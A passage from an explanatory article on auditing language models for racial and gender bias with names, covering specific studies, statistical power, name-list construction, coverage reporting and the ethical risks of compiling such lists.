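| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 5.9% |

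OpenAI's models first favored White names, then favored Black names, and then showed no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first overcorrected an older bias and then moved toward neutrality. That may be true of OpenAI, but it doesn't describe the industry, since three of the four models from 2026 still favored Black names. The claim that models favored White names in 2023 also rests on one model. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favored Black names and none significantly favored White names.

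The evidence is ambiguous on whether GPT-3.5-turbo was responding to race. It favored men and White applicants, whose names tokenizers keep whole more often than other names. A model that penalized rare or split names would show the same pattern, and one that penalized names it associated with lower-class families might too. These explanations fit the later models less well, because such penalties should hurt Black applicants. Deliberate training against racial bias is a likelier explanation, though Gao and colleagues didn't test for it.

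GPT-5.4-mini is an even clearer example of a model that responds to names without favoring either group. It made different decisions for 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The decisions favored the White name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random variation, which can occur even at settings meant to prevent it, and others may be reactions to particular names.

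In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate the pain of invented patients, using two names for each combination of race and gender. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Patients in the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on a 10-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the researchers might have concluded that the model took White men's pain less seriously.

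### A study that found no group differences

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loans and emergency-room triage. The study put 40 pairs of names, five for each combination of four races and two genders, on the same applications. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned before data collection showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

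The study tested whether models favor minorities when rating applicants one at a time but penalize them when ranking applicants side by side, as an earlier study of charitable aid had found. Its main comparison, between Black and White job applicants, showed no such reversal: the difference between formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Young and Matthews nevertheless cite this study as evidence that the choice between rating and ranking matters about as much as the group.

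Only the order of the applications had an effect comparable to the group differences. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group difference in the rankings, although the data can't establish which is really larger. Order mattered much more in Bhetwal's test of small models, where the odds of choosing the first of two names were 2.5 to 22 times those of choosing the second.

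Vohra and Ravikiran also corrected one of their own results. In a version with reworded instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below White names. Those names were accidentally on weaker applications, and once the researchers corrected for this, the gap fell to 0.01.

Some of the researchers' comparisons could not have revealed bias. When four candidates had identical applications and names suggesting different races, the models ranked them equal every time, as they did when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked to describe the request's purpose in their own words, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time in both cases. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applications that varied in quality, which the models described as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

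### What could these studies have detected?

"No significant difference" can mean that there is no bias or that the test was too small to find it. A common guide is the minimum detectable difference, the size of a true difference that a study would have an 80 percent chance of finding at the usual 5 percent significance level:

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} \approx 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

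In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the standard error of the gap between Black and White applicants' ratings was 0.023 points, so the smallest difference the study could detect was about 0.064 points on the 5-point scale. The original rankings were less precise, with a smallest detectable difference of 0.25 places out of four. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They have no equally tight limit for rankings in lending or triage.

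They also tested their method by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings. It estimated an added difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero.

Gao's study was also precise, with an interval for GPT-5.4-mini that excludes a gap of more than half a percentage point in either direction. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in pain ratings. They were less certain about opioid recommendations, because their first study, with only six cases, could not rule out a gap of 20 percentage points.

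Small tests can also exaggerate bias. Six random scores usually span a wider range than two. For a normal distribution, the average range is 2.53 standard deviations for six draws and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25 without any bias. Morla and colleagues initially missed this when they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. After correcting the error, they found only small differences in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest wherever the result was significant. They estimate that reliably detecting even a moderate bias would take about fifty sets of matched applications, and they had 12 or 24.

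All these limits apply to differences between names. To turn them into limits on racial bias, a tester has to know how often the models recognized race from the names. If a model mistakes unrecognized Black names for White ones, the measured penalty is the full penalty multiplied by the recognition rate, as in the earlier calculation for Claude 2.

If GPT-5.2 applied a 10-point penalty only when it recognized a name, the measured penalty would average 3.6 points for the Rosenman names, which it recognizes 35.6 percent of the time, and 0.9 points for the Elder and Hayes names, which it recognizes 8.6 percent of the time. The number of tests needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a tester would need about eight times as many prompts for the Rosenman names, and 135 times as many for the Elder and Hayes names, as they would need to detect the full 10 points.

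Vohra and Ravikiran also took their names from Elder and Hayes. They didn't measure how often the models recognized race, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have shrunk their results. Their limit of 0.052 places would become about 0.15 places if the models recognized race 35.6 percent of the time, and 0.60 places at 8.6 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies used different models, prompts and selections of names, and recognition may have been much better in the hiring test. Gao and colleagues used distinctively Black first names with surnames, which probably made race clearer, but they didn't report recognition rates either.

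A null result from a weak name test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, a null result lowered the probability of bias from 50 percent to about 17 percent because the test would have detected 80 percent of real biases. If it detected only 30 percent (also an invented figure), the probability would fall only to about 42 percent.

Outside the United States, it is even less certain that models recognize the group a name suggests. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed results from India. One study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts to suggest different castes, genders and regions, and found no significant effect. The second result could mean that the models linked the names to castes but this didn't affect how they judged the interviews,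 or that they didn't make the link.

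## How should names be chosen, and when should they not be used?

Testers should decide what they want to conclude, and about whom, before choosing names. Names work well for testing how a system treats people it takes to be members of a group, but badly for groups that few people could recognize from a name. Nobody should use a name alone to decide which group a person belongs to.

### The choices in order

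A tester first defines the group and the setting. "Black Americans", for example, may or may not include recent immigrants, whose surnames are often different. The setting matters because a name can suggest different things in different places. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and Gautam and colleagues note that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. The setting also determines which parts of a name the system receives. A hiring program normally receives a full name, while a chatbot may have only a first name from an earlier conversation.

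The tester then chooses whether to use first names, surnames or both. First names signal gender and age. They also usually signal race better than surnames do for Black Americans, while surnames usually work better for Asian and Hispanic Americans. With full names, the tester can change one part at a time. Morla and colleagues used the same surnames for the men and women of each race, so that wherever possible only the first name signaled gender.

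The best source of names depends on what the tester needs to know. Census tables are best for calculating coverage, birth records show when parents chose a name, and voter files show which first names and surnames occur together. Many testers instead reuse lists from earlier studies, but lists for different groups may follow different selection rules. Morla and colleagues took White and Black first names from the tradition of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had looked for distinctive names. They found no standard list of Hispanic names, so they used the most frequent names associated with Hispanic people. The Hispanic names are therefore probably more familiar to a model than the Black ones, and a model that favors familiar names regardless of group would seem to favor Hispanic applicants over Black ones.

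The tester then filters the names, mainly by setting a minimum number of bearers and a minimum distinctiveness. Bhetwal and colleagues found that models also respond to a name's age and popularity, so the tester should match the groups on both. To compare men and women, Gerszberg and colleagues took the 25 most popular names for each gender, assuming that these appear often enough in training data for a model to recognize them. This approach is reasonable for gender but would often fail for race, because racial groups share common names like Williams.

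### What do the most distinctive names represent?

The order in which filters are applied can completely change a list of names. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large employers, which contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 percent with distinctively Black names. The study used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and 26 surnames for each race, enough for almost 500 full names per combination.

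They started with the first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and added others from North Carolina speeding tickets. For the added names, they required that more than 90 percent of bearers belong to one race, then took the most common names that passed. For surnames, they reversed the order, first requiring at least 10,000 bearers in the 2010 census and then taking the names with the highest share of one race. The surname method therefore favors the most racially distinctive names, whereas the method for added first names favors common names that are distinctive enough to pass the cut-off.

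Nine of the 26 White surnames are typical of Amish and Mennonite families: Burkholder, Byler, Graber, Hershberger, Hostetler, Mast, Stoltzfus, Troyer and Yoder. These Protestant communities descend largely from Swiss and South German immigrants, and the Amish marry almost entirely within their church, which helps explain why so few people of other races have these names. Of the other 17, twelve are German, four Scandinavian and one, Gallagher, Irish. The list has no typically English surnames because Black and White Americans share so many of them.

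| | White surnames | Black surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 95–99% | 62–91% |
| Share of the group with a listed surname | about 0.9% | about 1.4% |
| Names with a narrower association | 9 Amish or Mennonite | 4 often Haitian (Francois, Jean, Louis, Pierre) and Muhammad |

The list includes nine Amish and Mennonite surnames, though many people named Yoder or Hostetler belong to neither church. The nine surnames belonged to about 171,000 people in 2010, fewer than one in 1,000 White Americans. But if the researchers' program drew every surname equally often, more than a third of the White applicants had one of the nine. The list therefore represents White Americans whose surnames Black Americans almost never share, rather than White Americans in general.

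This may not have mattered to the employers. Kline and colleagues detected no difference in how employers responded to different surnames of the same race. But each surname appeared on only about 1,600 applications, so its contact rate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Comparing the nine Amish and Mennonite surnames as a group with the other 17 could detect a smaller difference, of roughly 1.2 points.

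The result is also weak evidence about language models, which are now tested with the same names. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reused the list to test ten open models on hiring for 76 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date. Among the finished models (as opposed to the base versions that developers train further), five favored Black names by 1 to 5 percentage points, and none significantly favored White names.

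A model trained on text about the Amish may associate Stoltzfus with farming and little formal schooling, since most Amish children leave school after eighth grade. All the candidates in this test had bachelor's degrees. If a model scored candidates with the nine surnames 3 points lower, the average for White names would fall by about 1 point (3 × 9/26), as much as the racial gap in three of the five models. It is unknown whether this happened, but repeating the analysis without those surnames could test it.

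First names can suggest a candidate's age. Kline and colleagues chose names typical of people born between 1974 and 1979, such as Todd and Latonya. These names suit the older candidates in the 2026 test, aged 45 to 58, but not the younger ones, aged 22 to 35. All ten finished models chose the older candidates less often, by 1 to 13 points. If the names made the younger candidates seem older, the true age bias may be larger.

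A tester can avoid extreme surnames by setting a moderate threshold for distinctiveness and taking the most common names above it. This works less well for Black surnames, since Smalls is the only one on the list above 90 percent. The tester can also give both applicants a common surname such as Williams and use the first name to signal race, but that design leaves out people whose first names don't suggest a group.

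### Checking the signal and reporting coverage

Before the main test, the tester should ask people from the relevant country which group each name suggests, and should ask the model the same question in a separate request. That request should use the same format as the test, because GPT-5.2 recognized few Black names when a note gave only a first name. The tester need not drop the names that fail this check. Dropping them all would narrow the list again, so it is better to report results both for all names and for the recognized names alone.

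The tester should also check whether one name produces the whole result. Morla and colleagues recalculated their results with each name left out in turn, which would have exposed a case like Greg Baker in the study of pain ratings.

A report should give the number of names, the filters, the recognition rate and the coverage for each group. Coverage is much lower for full names than for first names or surnames alone. If the first names on a list cover 5 percent of a group and the surnames cover 1.4 percent, only about 0.07 percent of the group has both a listed first name and a listed surname, assuming that the two are unrelated. A test with such low coverage can still reveal bias, but readers need the coverage figure to judge how far the result extends, because the tester is assuming that the model would treat the other 99.93 percent the same way.

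### Finding names without a census table

American tables can't supply names for most of the world's ethnic groups. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, built GlobalBias, a dataset with ten first names for each of 40 groups (women and men of 20 ethnicities). They started with more than two million names that software had labeled by ethnicity and gender, and filtered them to about 35,000 first names. They embedded these with an OpenAI model, clustered them with k-means, and drew names at random from clusters in which more than half of the names belonged to one group.

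This selection method includes a recognition check, because a name qualifies only if its vector is similar to those of other names from its group. But it also excludes people whose names don't fit. For example, the Chinese women's names, which include Jingzhen, don't represent a Chinese American woman called Grace. Siddique and colleagues left out gender-neutral names because they doubted that such names represent gender-diverse people. The dataset also had no group of names that matched African Americans, so when the researchers checked their method against stereotypes listed in an earlier American survey, they had to discard the African American ones.

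They combined the 400 names with 730 descriptions and three sentence templates to make 876,000 sentences, then measured how predictable each sentence was for seven language models. A more predictable sentence suggests a stronger association between the name and the description. In Llama 3 8B, "terrorist" was associated with Arab men's names and "good at math" with Chinese women's names.

At least one group passed a 1 percent significance threshold for 147 of the 730 descriptions (20 percent), but that count alone is not evidence of widespread stereotyping. With 40 independent groups and no real associations, about 33 percent of descriptions would have a group pass by chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), although this comparison is rough because the groups' scores aren't independent. The specific results are more convincing because many match stereotypes that other researchers have documented.

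Chasalow and colleagues offer a different route with *ℓBISG*, which estimates people's groups from short lists of names. A language model can write the lists. A neural network learns which other names resemble those on each list, and k-means sorts all the names into clusters by their scores. As the surname Lee showed, resemblance to a list doesn't give the probability that someone belongs to the group. The method gets this probability by comparing where the names occur with where the groups live:

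$$P(\text{cluster} \mid \text{place}) = \sum_{\text{groups}} P(\text{cluster} \mid \text{group}) \times P(\text{group} \mid \text{place})$$

Take an invented minority that makes up 10 percent of one county and 40 percent of another. Names from a certain cluster belong to 8 percent of people in the first county and 26 percent in the second. If x is the share of the minority with such names and y is the share of everyone else, then:

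$$0.10x + 0.90y = 0.08 \qquad 0.40x + 0.60y = 0.26$$

The solution is x = 0.62 and y = 0.02. In the first county, a person with such a name therefore has about a 78 percent chance of belonging to the minority (0.062/0.08). In the second, the chance is about 95 percent (0.248/0.26). The calculation doesn't require a table of names by group, but it assumes that members of a group have the same mix of name clusters everywhere.

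Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on voters in Florida and North Carolina who had stated their race, on the complete 1900 US census, which counted Chinese and Japanese people separately, and on Lebanon's 2018 voter registry, which records religious sect. The method was about as accurate as BISG, its probabilities were about as reliable, and the two gave nearly identical estimates of disparities between groups.

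The lists helped most with small groups. Average precision measures how well a method ranks a group's members above everyone else, where 1 is perfect. With 500 clusters in Florida, it was 0.25 for Asian voters when clustering used the lists and 0.15 when it used only the names' vectors. With 100 clusters in Lebanon, the figures for the smallest sect, the Armenian Orthodox, were 0.69 and 0.64. In Florida, the lists' advantage mostly disappeared with more clusters.

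When nobody knows how many members of each group live in each place, the method needs stricter lists, in which no name on one group's list belongs to a member of another group. Putting Santos on either the Filipino American or the Hispanic American list would break this rule, because both groups include people with that name.

As with BISG, the accuracy of *ℓBISG* on real people doesn't show that a model under test links names to groups in the same way. A surname may be a strong clue to someone's sect in a particular Lebanese district, but a résumé may not mention the district, and the model may not have learned the pattern. *ℓBISG* is most useful to testers for finding candidate names and estimating coverage, but the names still have to pass the recognition check.

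### A large test that states whom it omits

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT is a good example of matching a test to its setting. Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. They used 30 first names from Social Security records to compare women and men, and another 320 to compare both races and genders.

One of their measures counted harmful stereotypes in pairs of replies. If ChatGPT suggests a teaching project to Mary and an engineering project to John, the difference may be due to chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that fit the reverse stereotype. The resulting rate for gender was below 0.1 percent in random chats. It was higher for requests to write a story, at more than 2 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1 percent in the newer models.

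How the model got the name also mattered. In GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the name came from the chatbot's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. A tester who supplied names only through the profile would have underestimated the bias.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English text, two genders and four races, drew mostly on American name data, and did not test for bias by age, veteran status or social class. They also point out that changing the name cannot reveal bias triggered by how people write or what they ask about. Few other papers on name tests state their limits so clearly, but readers also need to know what share of each included group has names like those on the list.

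### Should researchers give up names?

Gautam and colleagues agree with Lockhart and colleagues that analyses can include everyone only if researchers stop using names to infer individuals' gender or race, so better lists of names would not resolve their objection. Researchers can measure their error rate only by asking people who they are, and they have to do so again for each new population. Whether researchers guess at unclear names or drop them, they do the most harm to the people whom records already represent worst. Gautam and colleagues consider that harm unacceptable even when the purpose is fairness.

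Defenders of name tests can reply that real systems receive names and may act on them. An employer who rejects an applicant named Lakisha because she seems Black has treated her unfairly, however she describes herself. Kline and colleagues write that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has nominally violated the US Civil Rights Act. Many people also expect others to judge them by their names. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which 19 percent of job applicants had changed their names because they feared discrimination.

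Gautam and colleagues accept much of this reply, but their objections grow as the claims move from names to people.

| Claim | Does the objection apply? | What defenders can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores Lakisha lower than Emily | No | Real applicants have these names |
| The model marks down applicants it takes to be Black | Partly, since perceptions of a name vary by place | A recognition check can test the link |
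| The model treats Black people worse | Largely, since many have other names | Coverage figures and other cues can support the claim |
| A lender rejected more Black applicants | Yes, unless self-reports show the error rate | Estimates for whole groups can be checked on similar people |
| This applicant is Black | Yes | Nothing, except to ask the applicant |

The lending case is the hardest. Lenders' records often omit race because of legal or privacy rules, so refusing to estimate it could leave discrimination undetected. Chasalow and colleagues estimate probabilities of race and use them only for group averages, so nobody is labelled. Their argument is good for Florida, where they could compare the estimates with voters' own answers, but much weaker for a country with no such records. The defenders' reply about real systems doesn't help here, because the purpose is to learn who the applicants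 are, not how the lender reacted to their names.

Even if tests stopped using names, models could still infer demographic groups from other cues. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine open models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés that had no names. A developer who removes names from applications therefore still needs to test for bias using other cues.

### When a list could endanger people

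A name list that helps a tester find members of a minority can also help a government or militia find them. The European Union's AI Act tries to limit such uses, but as Gautam and colleagues point out, it can't restrain authoritarian governments elsewhere. Methods such as *ℓBISG* increase the risk because they are free to download and need only short lists, which a language model can write. Information about group membership can endanger lives, as it did during Lebanon's civil war of 1975 to 1990, when militias killed people at checkpoints because of the sect on their identity cards.

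The danger of publishing a list of names depends on the group and the place. A list of Amish surnames adds little to what most people in Pennsylvania already know, but a list of names from a persecuted sect could get people killed, even if many guesses based on it were wrong. Testers can publish their selection method, coverage and overall results, and share the names only with researchers who need to check the work. Withholding the names makes the test harder to repeat, but the risk may justify it.

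For some groups, such as persecuted religious minorities, the tester shouldn't compile a list of names at all, because someone could use it to find real members. An invented application can instead state that the applicant belongs to the group, or mention volunteering at one of its places of worship. Such a test would miss bias that only a name triggers.
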